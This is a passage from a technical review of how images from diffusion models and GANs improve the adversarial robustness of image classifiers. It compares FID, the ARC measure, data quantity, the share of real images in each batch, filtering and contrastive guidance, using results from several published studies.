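| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.07% | 49.10% |

The first row shows a conventional distortion that blends two training images. The blended images stay very close to the training set, and four other common distortions show the same pattern more weakly. For example, 60% of CutMix images have their nearest neighbour in the training set and only 7% in the test set. This fits the finding that such distortions do little for adversarial training.

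The share of neighbours among a generator's own images ranks the five sources in the same order as robust accuracy does, but FID does not. It is less clear whether these measures explain why StyleGAN2 did worse than DDPM. Gowal and colleagues note that StyleGAN2 images are nearer to the training set than to the test set, which suggests slight memorisation. But the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 10,000 images. When they repeated the measurement with features from another network, DDPM images were also nearer to the training set (31.2% against 26.4%).

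The better-supported difference is that StyleGAN2 images more often have another StyleGAN2 image as their nearest neighbour (44.65% against 41.54%), so they are either slightly less varied or slightly further from real photographs. This three-point difference seems small as an explanation for a loss of 2.56 points in robust accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues warn that Euclidean distance between Inception features is an inaccurate measure.

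### Blurry images that still help

Even very unrealistic images can improve robustness somewhat. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew 100,000 samples from each Gaussian. The samples are blurs of colour, but they raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when real images made up 80% of each batch.

That figure probably overstates the gain slightly, because 80% was the best of several shares. But every share from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Gowal and colleagues compare the gain to that from TRADES or weight averaging. The gain is about a seventh of that from DDPM images, so most of the benefit depends on what the images look like.

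### Testing labels, closeness and coverage separately

Gowal and colleagues then tested the conditions from their theory one at a time. To vary label accuracy, they had ordinary classifiers of different quality label the same million DDPM images.

| Accuracy of the labelling classifier | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 95.68% | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| 74.47% | 58.15% | 59.83% |
| No generated images | 54.44% | 57.14% |

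Using a labeller that made about six times as many mistakes lowered the smaller network's score by 2.6 points and the larger one's by 3.8. Both networks still kept more than 40% of their gain, probably in part because the TRADES penalty does not use labels.

Closeness to the real distribution is harder to vary, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Gowal and colleagues therefore treated the distribution of BigGAN images as the real one. They trained classifiers on mixtures of Gaussian and BigGAN images and tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images grew, robust accuracy rose and the differences between small and large networks shrank.

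To test the effect of coverage, they kept 99% of the training data as Gaussian images and filled the remaining 1% with BigGAN images, increasing the number of classes from zero to all ten. Large networks gained much more from the added classes than small ones. With all ten classes, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of a ResNet-18, although both were trained on the same 1% of useful images. This supports the theoretical claim that a network with enough capacity can learn from a few good images among many poor ones.

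However, BigGAN images are a much easier test than photographs. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10s only on generated images, then tested them on real images and on new images from the same generator. With DDPM images, robust accuracy was 58.43% on the real test set, and the gap between generated and real images was 5.74 points. With BigGAN images, robust accuracy on the real test set was 43.34%, and the gap was 51.61 points. A classifier can evidently become very robust on BigGAN images by learning features that fail on real ones. The experiments that use BigGAN images in place of real data therefore support the mechanism, but they do not show how much 1% of good images would help on CIFAR-10 itself.

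These runs also show that including real images in each batch hides much of the difference between generators. BigGAN is 15 points behind DDPM when the classifier is trained only on generated images, but less than five points behind when it is also trained on real ones.

### FID within one diffusion model

Wang and colleagues varied image quality in a more controlled way, changing only the number of sampling steps in EDM. With too few steps, the sampler removes noise too coarsely and produces damaged images. For each number of steps, they generated one set of images with the class-conditional EDM and another with the unconditional EDM, then trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each set.

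| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25% | 1.99 | 62.33% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Going from five to ten steps lowered the FID of the class-conditional images by 33 and added five points of robust accuracy. Going from ten to 20 added another half point. Beyond 20 steps, both FID and robust accuracy got slightly worse. From 15 steps upwards, the class-conditional results differ by at most 0.32 points, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, but their order still follows FID almost exactly. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy.

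The five-step figures may contain a small error. Both networks are less accurate under 40-step PGD than under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is the stronger test. The difference is less than half a point, so it does not affect the trend.

Two further comparisons in the same paper show the same link between FID and robust accuracy. In the first, Wang and colleagues took an unconditional diffusion model from 2021 and changed only the sampler. As FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then 2.98, robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then 61.46%. In the second, they compared two versions of EDM with different network designs, which had nearly equal FIDs (1.82 and 1.83) and nearly equal robust accuracies (63.35% and 63.29%). Bartoldson and colleagues later relied on this link when they included FID in a formula for predicting a classifier's loss under attack.

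Improving images that are already good adds little robustness. In the sampler comparison, lowering FID by seven improved robustness by less than one point, about as much as adding the blurry Gaussian images to real ones did.

### Class-conditional and unconditional generation

Class-conditional images gave better results at every number of steps. At 20 steps, robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher with them. Sampling took almost the same time.

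The table suggests that the advantage of class-conditional images has a cause other than lower FID. Class-conditional images sampled in ten steps had a worse FID than unconditional images sampled in 20 (2.48 against 1.96), yet gave 0.36 points more robust accuracy. FID does not take labels into account, and the unconditional images had pseudo-labels from a classifier that was right on 96.15% of test images. Wang and colleagues also used these pseudo-labels to decide which images to keep. The advantage of class conditioning could therefore come from the labels, the selection or the images themselves.

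Results on other datasets also suggest that labels matter. Replacing DDPM with EDM lowered FID by 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose by 4.84 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.95 on SVHN. The pseudo-labels for the DDPM images were much less reliable on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN, where the labeller was right on 96.54% of test images. Labelling each EDM image with the class requested from the generator could therefore remove more errors on CIFAR-100. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

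Class conditioning does not make up for a weak generator. When Sehwag and colleagues compared seven generators, the best was an unconditional DDPM and the three worst were class-conditional GANs.

### ARC, a measure built for robustness

For each of seven generators, DDPM and six GANs, Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated CIFAR-10 images, with no real images, and measured its robust accuracy on the real test set. Lower is better for both FID and ARC, the measure they proposed to replace FID.

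| Generator | Robust accuracy | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

FID is a poor predictor of which generator will give the most robust accuracy. DiffBigGAN has about a third of the FID of WGAN-ALP (lower is better) but gave 11 points less robust accuracy. Ranking by FID placed generators an average of 1.7 ranks from their true positions, compared with about 2.3 for a random order. Computing FID with features from a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of Inception did not help, since this version ranked DiffBigGAN second.

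ARC is based on the idea that two sets of images should be hard for a network to tell apart if they are close. But an ordinary ResNet-18 could separate generated images from real ones with at least 98.3% accuracy for all seven generators, so its accuracy is of little use for ranking them. The network can rely on tiny traces that an attacker could easily erase.

Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an attacker change every image by up to $\varepsilon$ before the network, called a discriminator, sees it. With $P$ for real images and $Q$ for generated ones, the robust accuracy of a discriminator $\sigma$ is

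$$\mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\sigma(x')=1\ \text{for all }x'\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }x\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{z\sim Q}\big[\sigma(z')=0\ \text{for all }z'\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }z\big]$$

ARC adds up how far the best discriminator stays above guessing as the attacker gets stronger:

$$\mathrm{ARC}(P,Q)=\int_0^\infty\Big(\max_\sigma \mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon(\sigma)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

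In practice, the measurement takes three steps:

1. For one value of $\varepsilon$, adversarially train a ResNet-18 to distinguish real from generated images.
2. Attack it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images that it has not seen, and record its accuracy.
3. Repeat this for other values of $\varepsilon$, plot accuracy against $\varepsilon$, and take the area between the curve and the 50% line.

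For DDPM, the curve drops almost to 50% at very small changes, so the area under it is tiny. The GAN images remain recognisable under much larger changes.

ARC is related to the conditional Wasserstein distance, which bounds the loss of robustness between generated and real images. Suppose that a real and a generated image of the same class are a distance $r$ apart. An attacker who can move each of them by $r/2$ can turn both into the picture halfway between, and then the discriminator can only guess. The pair therefore adds at most ½ to the integral while $\varepsilon$ is below $r/2$, which is an area of $r/4$. Averaging over the best pairing of images gives

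$$\mathrm{cwd}(P,Q)\ \ge\ 4\,\mathrm{ARC}(P,Q)$$

This bounds the distance only from below. A large ARC proves that a generator is far from the real distribution, but a small one does not prove that it is close. For example, if an otherwise perfect generator swapped the labels "cat" and "dog", ARC would be zero because the discriminator never sees labels, while the conditional Wasserstein distance would be large. A poorly trained discriminator also lowers the measured ARC, which makes a generator look closer to the real distribution than it is.

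The main evidence for ARC is that it ranked all seven generators correctly in the experiment, which a random ordering would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of doing. The last three generators are within 1.3 points of each other, so their order might change in another run, but the overall pattern is clear. ARC was less accurate for ordinary training, where it ranked StyleGAN above WGAN-ALP and E2GAN even though StyleGAN gave slightly lower clean accuracy.

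ARC saves little work, since it takes several rounds of adversarial training for each generator. Training one small classifier on the generated images and testing it on real ones is a more direct way to choose a generator. ARC is more useful for its explanation that generated images help when their differences from real ones are small enough for an attacker to erase.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared DDPM with a leading GAN using classifiers trained on both real and generated images. They used a WRN-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18s for the other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the ImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels.

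| Dataset | No generated images | Images from a GAN | Images from DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.1% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| CelebA | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet | 28.1% | 28.2% | 28.4% |

On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN images slightly lowered robust accuracy, whereas StyleGAN2 images raised it by 3.73 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because Gowal and colleagues tuned the share of real images for each generator. On the other two datasets, the GAN did almost as well as the diffusion model, so the large advantage of diffusion models may be partly specific to CIFAR-10.

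### Reconciling the two results on FID

Wang and colleagues found that FID predicts robust accuracy, while Sehwag and colleagues found that it does not. Comparing the results of Wang and colleagues with those of Gowal and colleagues supports both findings. All the networks below are WRN-28-10s trained with a million generated images.

| Images | Group | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, class-conditional, 5 steps | Wang and colleagues | 35.54 | 57.78% |
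| BigGAN | Gowal and colleagues | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| 2021 diffusion model, original sampler | Wang and colleagues | 10.06 | 60.53% |
| EDM, unconditional, 10 steps | Wang and colleagues | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| StyleGAN2 | Gowal and colleagues | 2.57 | 58.17% |

Robustness improves steadily as FID falls with both diffusion and GAN images, but GAN images are several points behind at a similar FID. Even the damaged five-step EDM images did better than BigGAN images with less than half their FID. Differences in training are unlikely to explain gaps of two to four points, because the two groups had nearly equal results without generated images.

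A plausible reason is that changing the sampler makes the same kind of flaw larger or smaller, and FID tracks its size, whereas different kinds of generator have different flaws. FID weighs those flaws by their effect on the average features of clean images, which may not match their effect on a classifier under attack.

FID can be misleading even for a single generator if its images are deliberately altered. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) disputes Wang and colleagues' conclusion, based on an experiment in which generated TinyImageNet images were repainted in other visual styles. A classifier trained only on generated images had the highest clean accuracy when 80% of them were repainted, despite a poor FID of 28.87, and the highest robustness when all of them were. The study measured robustness to corrupted images rather than adversarial examples,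 so the result may not apply to adversarial training.

### Whether image quality is the main factor

A newer comparison, *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026), also supports looking at what a classifier can detect. Kua and Song trained a variational autoencoder, a DDPM, a related diffusion model and a flow-matching model, which learns to turn noise into an image along a simple path. The last three shared one network design, and all four were trained only on the classifier's own training data. Kua and Song measured the clean accuracy of four classifiers on six datasets, using ordinary training.

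They measure closeness by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions assign to any one set of images. They could not compute this distance, but the difference between a classifier's error rates on real and generated images gives a lower bound on it. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger lower bound tended to help less. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most accurate type of classifier gained the least.

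Conventional distortions of real images matched most of the largest gains in that study. Such distortions add little in adversarial training, however, so a ranking of generators for ordinary training may not hold for robustness.

Huang and colleagues note that earlier work mostly credits better images for the gains, but suggest that quality "might not be the most essential factor". They cite an earlier observation that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, which could help a classifier rely on fewer and more general features. They did not test this idea, but offer it as a direction for future work.

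By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training images fell as they added more EDM images, and concluded that the set includes images that are hard to classify robustly and therefore useful. But a larger training set is also harder to memorise, which would lower training accuracy even if no single image were hard. The two views are compatible if most generated images are easy to classify and a few are hard.

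Being easy to classify is not enough for generated images to improve robustness much, because BigGAN images are by far the easiest to classify robustly and add only 1.55 points. Quality as measured by FID is not enough either, as StyleGAN2 shows. Huang and colleagues may still be right about the best current diffusion models, where lowering FID from 2.48 to 1.82 added only half a point. A direct test would compare sets of diffusion images that are equally close to real images but differ in how easy they are to classify.

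## Experiments on the number, choice and mixing of generated images

About half a million images from a good diffusion model are enough to end robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 in a 400-epoch training run. Larger sets help mainly when training also lasts longer or the network is larger. The exact ratio of real to generated images matters less, at least near the best ratio. Attempts to select or generate especially useful images have mostly added a few tenths of a point.

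### How many images are enough

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with up to 50 million EDM images, keeping the batch size at 512 and the share of real images at 0.3. The third column below gives robust accuracy with early stopping, taken at the epoch that did best on held-out images. The last column is calculated from the length of the run, which processes 14 million generated images, counting repeats.

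| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at epoch 400 | Times each generated image appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | – |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 280 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | 14 |
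| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 2.8 |
| 10 million | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% | 1.4 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% | 0.7 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.3 |

Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy drops by 9.1 points between its best epoch and the end of training. By then its training loss is close to zero, and its robust accuracy is almost 60 points higher on training images than on test images. The drop from the best epoch shrinks to 5.4 points with 100,000 generated images and 0.8 points with 200,000. With 500,000 or more, there is no drop, and the best epoch comes near the end of training.

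The first 50,000 generated images double the size of the training set but add only 1.3 points with early stopping. This may be partly because the share of real images is fixed at 0.3, so training uses each of these generated images 280 times and each real one only 120 times, although the real ones are presumably at least as useful. A higher share of real images might work better with so few generated ones.

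Increasing the set from 500,000 to 50 million images adds only 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network has too little capacity to use all the images. Another, simpler reason is that a 400-epoch run is too short to get through the largest sets. It leaves at least 36 million of the 50 million images unused. If the draws are independent, training uses about 10 million different images from the set of 20 million and 12 million from the set of 50 million. The last two rows therefore describe almost the same experiment and cannot show whether the additional images would be useful in a longer run.

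The average relevance of generated images does not fall as the set grows, even to 50 million images, whereas the ranked web images of 2020 became less relevant further down the list.

Sehwag and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on between 2,000 and 10 million StyleGAN images, with no real images. Clean and robust accuracy kept rising with the number of images throughout this range, both on new StyleGAN images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. When they kept only two classes, automobiles and trucks, adversarial training with enough images barely reduced clean accuracy. They used a PGD attack of only four steps for both training and testing to save computation, so the trend is more reliable than the exact accuracies.

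### Longer training and larger networks

Large sets of generated images make much longer training worthwhile. Wang and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 on 20 million images for six lengths of time, with a batch size of 2,048 and a real-image share of 0.2. The table gives accuracy at the end of each run.

| Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91.45% | 63.84% |
| 800 | 92.14% | 65.63% |
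| 1,200 | 92.32% | 66.60% |
| 1,600 | 92.61% | 67.10% |
| 2,000 | 92.55% | 67.17% |
| 2,400 | 92.54% | 67.30% |

Nearly all the gain in robust accuracy comes in the first 1,600 epochs. The last 800 epochs add 0.2 points, which is not far above the variation between runs, and clean accuracy does not improve.

How much a longer run helps depends on the number of generated images. The next table compares 400 with 800 epochs, using early stopping.

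| Generated images | 400 epochs | 800 epochs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.57% | 53.13% | −1.44 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.96% | +0.61 |
| 5 million | 64.25% | 65.53% | +1.28 |
| 20 million | 63.69% | 65.66% | +1.97 |

In the rows for 1 million and 5 million images, the batch size also rose from 512 to 1,024, but this probably had little effect. A longer run on a small set mostly repeats images the network has already learned, whereas a large set keeps supplying new ones.

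Large sets of generated images help more in long training runs. With 1,600 epochs, a batch size of 2,048 and a share of 0.2, the WRN-28-10 reached 66.34% with 5 million images, 67.14% with 20 million and 67.17% with 50 million. Going from 5 million to 20 million images added 0.80 points, compared with 0.22 points in the 400-epoch runs.

Increasing the number of generated images from 20 million to 50 million brought no measurable gain, and this time a short run is not the reason. A 1,600-epoch run draws 64 million generated images, with repeats, so the network sees about 36 million different ones from the larger set and 19 million from the smaller. For this network, seeing a generated image about three times is apparently as good as seeing three different images.

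Larger networks might be able to use more images. With EDM, increasing the number of images from 1 million to 50 million and training for much longer than the original 400 epochs raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points for the WRN-28-10 and 5.2 points for the WRN-70-16. On CIFAR-100 the gains were 3.2 and 4.0 points. The larger network trained for 2,000 epochs and the smaller for 1,600, but the smaller one barely improved on CIFAR-10 when its training was extended from 1,600 to 2,000 epochs, so the difference in training length probably explains little of the larger network's greater gain.

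Gowal and colleagues' results with DDPM images do not show the same pattern. Going from 1 million images and 400 epochs to 100 million images and 2,000 epochs raised the WRN-28-10 by 2.65 points and the WRN-70-16 by 2.52. Perhaps the flaws in DDPM images limited both networks before their capacity did, but nobody has tested this directly.

### The share of real images

Each batch needs a balance between real images, which follow the right distribution but repeat often, and generated ones, which are more varied but less accurate. Gowal and colleagues describe a higher share of real images as a trade of variety for realism, and found that the best share differs between generators. Better generators need fewer real images alongside them, as these shares from the CIFAR-10, SVHN and TinyImageNet experiments show:

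| Generated images | Dataset | Share of real images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for each class | CIFAR-10 | 0.8 |
| DDPM (Sehwag and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.4 |
| EDM, 1 million | CIFAR-10 | 0.3 |
| EDM, 5 million or more | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 |
| DDPM | SVHN | 0.4 |
| EDM | SVHN | 0.2 |
| EDM trained on TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | 0.4 |
| DDPM trained on ImageNet | TinyImageNet | 0.3 |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | TinyImageNet | 0.2 |

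The CIFAR-10 values come from searches over several shares. Some of the other values may not come from a search, but they fit the pattern.

Sehwag and colleagues apply their 0.4 through the training loss. Their batches always contain equal numbers of real and generated images, and the loss gives the real half a weight of 0.4 and the generated half a weight of 0.6. On average this should have much the same effect as changing the proportions in the batch, but it means attacking as many real images as generated ones. Their training time also doubled, because they added the generated images to each batch instead of replacing some of the real ones.

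Small errors in the share hardly matter. With 5 million EDM images, Wang and colleagues compared 0.2 with 0.3 in three setups:

| Batch size | Epochs | Share of 0.2 | Share of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 400 | 64.25% | 64.05% |
| 1,024 | 800 | 65.53% | 65.40% |
| 2,048 | 1,600 | 66.34% | 66.29% |

The lower share of original images was better each time, but by at most 0.2 points. A badly chosen share can reduce robustness more when the generator is poor. With the blurry Gaussian images, shares below 0.5 gave lower robust accuracy than training without generated images. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity.

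### Training on generated images alone

A classifier trained only on generated images can be more robust than one trained on real images. Gowal and colleagues showed this with a WRN-28-10, and Sehwag and colleagues showed it with a ResNet-18. In both studies, each generated set used without real images contained a million images.

| Training images | WRN-28-10 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | 54.44% | 48.7% |
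| DDPM images only | 58.43% | 53.1% |
| GAN images only | 43.34% (BigGAN) | 45.0% (StyleGAN) |
| Real and DDPM images | 60.73% | 55.6% |

Models trained only on DDPM images scored about four points higher than models trained on the real images in both studies. Training only on GAN images gave much lower scores than training on the real ones. Wang and colleagues also found that a million EDM images worked better than the real training set.

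The experiment shows that training on a million generated images, which only approximate the data distribution, can produce a more robust model than training on the 50,000 original images. Gowal and colleagues explain that DDPM produces many more images than the original dataset contains, and that these images are varied and high-quality.

Adding the real images back improved the WRN-28-10 by another 2.3 points and the ResNet-18 by 2.5. However, the ResNet-18 also had 10 million DDPM images instead of 1 million, so some of its gain may come from the larger set.

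Leaving out the real images lowers robust accuracy less when the generator is better. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% with a classifier trained only on generated images. This is two points below the 73.71% they reached when they included real images, but one point above the 70.69% of the best classifier from Wang and colleagues, which had real images in every batch. Newer generators and a different training setup contributed to the improvement over Wang and colleagues' result.

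In all of these comparisons, the generated set is also much larger than the real one. Ouyang and colleagues compared equal numbers of images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A small network trained on 5,000 generated digits was more accurate, with and without an attack, than one trained on 5,000 real digits. This would mean that a generated digit can be more useful than a real one, but it is unclear how much data the generator had. The main text describes a diffusion model limited to the real digits in each experiment, while the appendix refers to a pretrained one. If the pretrained model had learned from all 60,000 digits in MNIST, the comparison would favour the generated images.

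### CutMix and other distortions

Conventional distortions can also reduce robust overfitting, but they stop helping once there are enough generated images. The clearest example of the benefit is CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by 3.06 points without extra data. Three earlier papers had found no benefit from such distortions.

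Weight averaging explains the difference. Without it, the best robust accuracy with CutMix was about the same as with ordinary random cropping, but it stayed high until the end of training, whereas with cropping it fell soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Averaging parameters works somewhat like a vote among versions of the network, so it helps most when all the versions are good and make different mistakes. CutMix keeps the late versions good, and Rebuffi and colleagues also checked whether the mistakes differ. They found that versions from different points in training had the same overall accuracy but differed on individual images.

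Two other distortions fit this account. Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, did not prevent overfitting and gained less from averaging than CutMix did. Mixup, which blends two whole images, prevented overfitting and gained a lot from averaging, but it started from a lower accuracy and ended only 0.91 points above ordinary cropping. The distortion therefore has to be strong enough to stop overfitting without making the images too hard to learn from.

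With CutMix, a WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% without extra data, compared with the earlier record of 57.14%. For the smaller network, CutMix helped about half as much as a million DDPM images and a third as much as a million EDM images.

The gains do not add up. Wang and colleagues tried CutMix and four other schemes with a million EDM images:

| Distortion | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random shift and flip | 63.35% |
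| Cutout | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 62.81% |

CutMix now lowers robust accuracy by half a point, which is more than the variation between runs. IDBH, a scheme designed for adversarial training, was the best of these without extra data, but it also gives no improvement here.

The likely explanation is that a million EDM images have already ended robust overfitting, so CutMix has nothing left to prevent. The late versions of the network are good without it, and weight averaging can already make full use of them. CutMix then only does harm, by training the network on patched images that never occur in the test set. Wang and colleagues did not test the cause. They suggest that the effect of such distortions depends on their implementation, since Gowal and colleagues had found CutMix compatible with generated images. The first explanation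 could be tested by trying CutMix with only 100,000 generated images, where robust overfitting still causes a loss of 5.4 points and CutMix should therefore help.

### Filtering by a classifier's confidence

Each generated image takes the same amount of compute to train on, but some may improve the classifier more than others. The most common selection method keeps the images that an ordinary classifier labels with the most confidence. Wang and colleagues used this method to cut 5 million images to 1 million.

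The paper reports no comparison with a random million images, so the gain from filtering is unknown. Filtering did do worse than keeping everything. In the 400-epoch runs, the filtered million gave 63.35% and the unfiltered 5 million gave 64.05%. Training takes equally long either way, and both require sampling all 5 million images, so filtering saves only storage.

Filtering has a clearer purpose when the generator is unconditional, because the classifier's confidence then also indicates whether the pseudo-label is right. Keeping only the images with the highest confidence removes many labelling errors. But the classifier is most confident on typical, easy images, so the filtered set probably has less variety.

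Sehwag and colleagues tested a filter that removed only images with doubtful labels. They labelled DDPM images with several classifiers, all at least 98.5% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set, and found that the classifiers disagreed on up to 10% of the images, some of which were unrealistic or hard even for people to label. The filter removed an image if two of the classifiers disagreed about it and both were less than 90% confident. This raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points, so doubtful images apparently do little harm, at least when the labelling classifier is very good.

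Class balance seems to need little attention on CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues used unconditional DDPM images whose labels were almost evenly spread over the ten classes without any correction.

### The synthetic score

Sehwag and colleagues also scored each image by how easily it can pass as real. They used the robust discriminator behind their ARC measure. For a generated image $x$, the synthetic score is

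$$s(x)=\min_{x'\,:\,\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\sigma(x')$$

with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25/255, a change of a quarter of one brightness level. For this score, $\sigma$ has to stand for the probability that the image is generated, the reverse of its role in the ARC formula. A low score means that a tiny change is enough to make the discriminator take the image for a real one, and these are the images to keep.

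To test whether the score identifies useful images, they sorted 6 million DDPM images by it and split them into ten groups of 600,000. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real images. Training on groups with lower scores gave higher robust accuracy, and the best group was up to four points ahead of the worst.

In practice the benefit was much smaller. Sehwag and colleagues generated 15 million images, kept the 10 million with the lowest scores, and compared them with 10 million chosen at random:

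| Classifier | Threat model | Random images | Lowest scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 55.6% | 55.7% | 0.1 |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ∞ | 60.3% | 60.6% | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 74.0% | 74.4% | 0.4 |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 77.8% | 0.7 |

All four gains are positive, which makes a real effect likely, but the two for ℓ∞ are small enough to be due to chance. The four-point difference shrinks because the experiment removes only the worst third of the images. A random selection already consists mostly of images from the better groups, and the network can learn mostly from those. A stricter selection might gain more per image, but it would leave a smaller set or require generating more images.

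Sampling a million DDPM images took 23.8 hours on four graphics cards, so generating the 5 million discarded images took about five days. EDM takes only about 2.2 hours per million on four newer processors. This weakens the case for careful selection, because generating more images now takes little computation compared with training on them.

### Contrastive guidance

Instead of discarding images, Ouyang and colleagues changed the sampling process so that the diffusion model produces more useful ones. Their Gaussian theory had suggested that generated images help more when their classes are easier to tell apart. They therefore add a contrastive loss, which measures whether an image is close to one chosen partner and far from the other images in its batch:

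$$\ell(x,x_p)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x_p)/T\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x_k)/T\big)}$$

Here $f$ gives the features that an ordinary classifier extracts from an image, $x_p$ is the partner, the sum runs over the other images in the batch, and $T$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. In the simplest version, the partner is the same image one sampling step earlier. At each step, the sampler replaces its usual noise estimate with

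$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(x_t,x_p)$$

Sampling subtracts the estimated noise, so the added gradient moves the image in the direction that lowers the contrastive loss. The weight λ controls how strongly the gradient moves the image. The diffusion model does not need retraining.

This loss also pushes apart images of the same class. When Ouyang and colleagues tried it on two Gaussian classes, the points of each class spread out into a ring, and the classes did not become more distinct. A second version of the loss concentrates on the images that look most alike and corrects for the chance that they share a class. In the Gaussian example, the classes separated clearly only when this version also used the true class labels.

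The gains on CIFAR-10 were small. Each figure below is the mean robust accuracy of three WRN-28-10 runs, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.28 points. DDIM samples faster from the same kind of diffusion model.

| Sampler | Generated images | Without guidance | With guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | +0.31 |
| DDIM | 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | +0.41 |
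| DDIM | 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | +0.14 |
| DDPM | 50,000 | 56.30% | 56.18% | −0.12 |
| DDPM | 200,000 | 58.28% | 58.62% | +0.34 |
| DDPM | 1 million | 59.03% | 59.74% | +0.71 |

Ouyang and colleagues write that guidance is better for every amount of data, but it was slightly worse with 50,000 DDPM images. Guidance adds 0.3 points on average over the six comparisons. Going from 50,000 to 200,000 unguided images adds between 1.5 and 2.0 points, so using more images improves robustness much more than guidance does.

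The results with plain adversarial training instead of TRADES are less consistent. Guidance changed robust accuracy by −0.23 to +1.65 points. The largest gain again came with a million DDPM images, but Ouyang and colleagues give no standard deviations for these runs.

The experiments also included a dataset of traffic signs with about 39,000 training images in 43 classes. Ordinary DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01%, a gain as large as any on CIFAR-10. Guidance added only another 0.26 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

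### Easy or hard images

Ouyang and colleagues compared four rules for choosing which generated images to keep. Two favour images with a large gradient of the training loss, which are hard for the classifier and might therefore be more useful for training. A third, based on entropy, instead favours images that an ordinary classifier labels confidently. The fourth sums each image's distances to all class centres and keeps the images with the smallest totals. It is meant to find distinct images, but as described it would favour those that lie between classes.

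| Rule | Images | 50,000 kept | 200,000 kept | 1 million kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance | Unguided | 49.49% | 54.90% | 56.08% |
| Largest gradient, ordinary loss | Guided | 49.47% | 55.17% | 57.11% |
| Largest gradient, adversarial loss | Guided | 55.23% | 55.42% | 57.18% |
| Lowest entropy | Guided | 53.91% | 55.79% | 56.84% |

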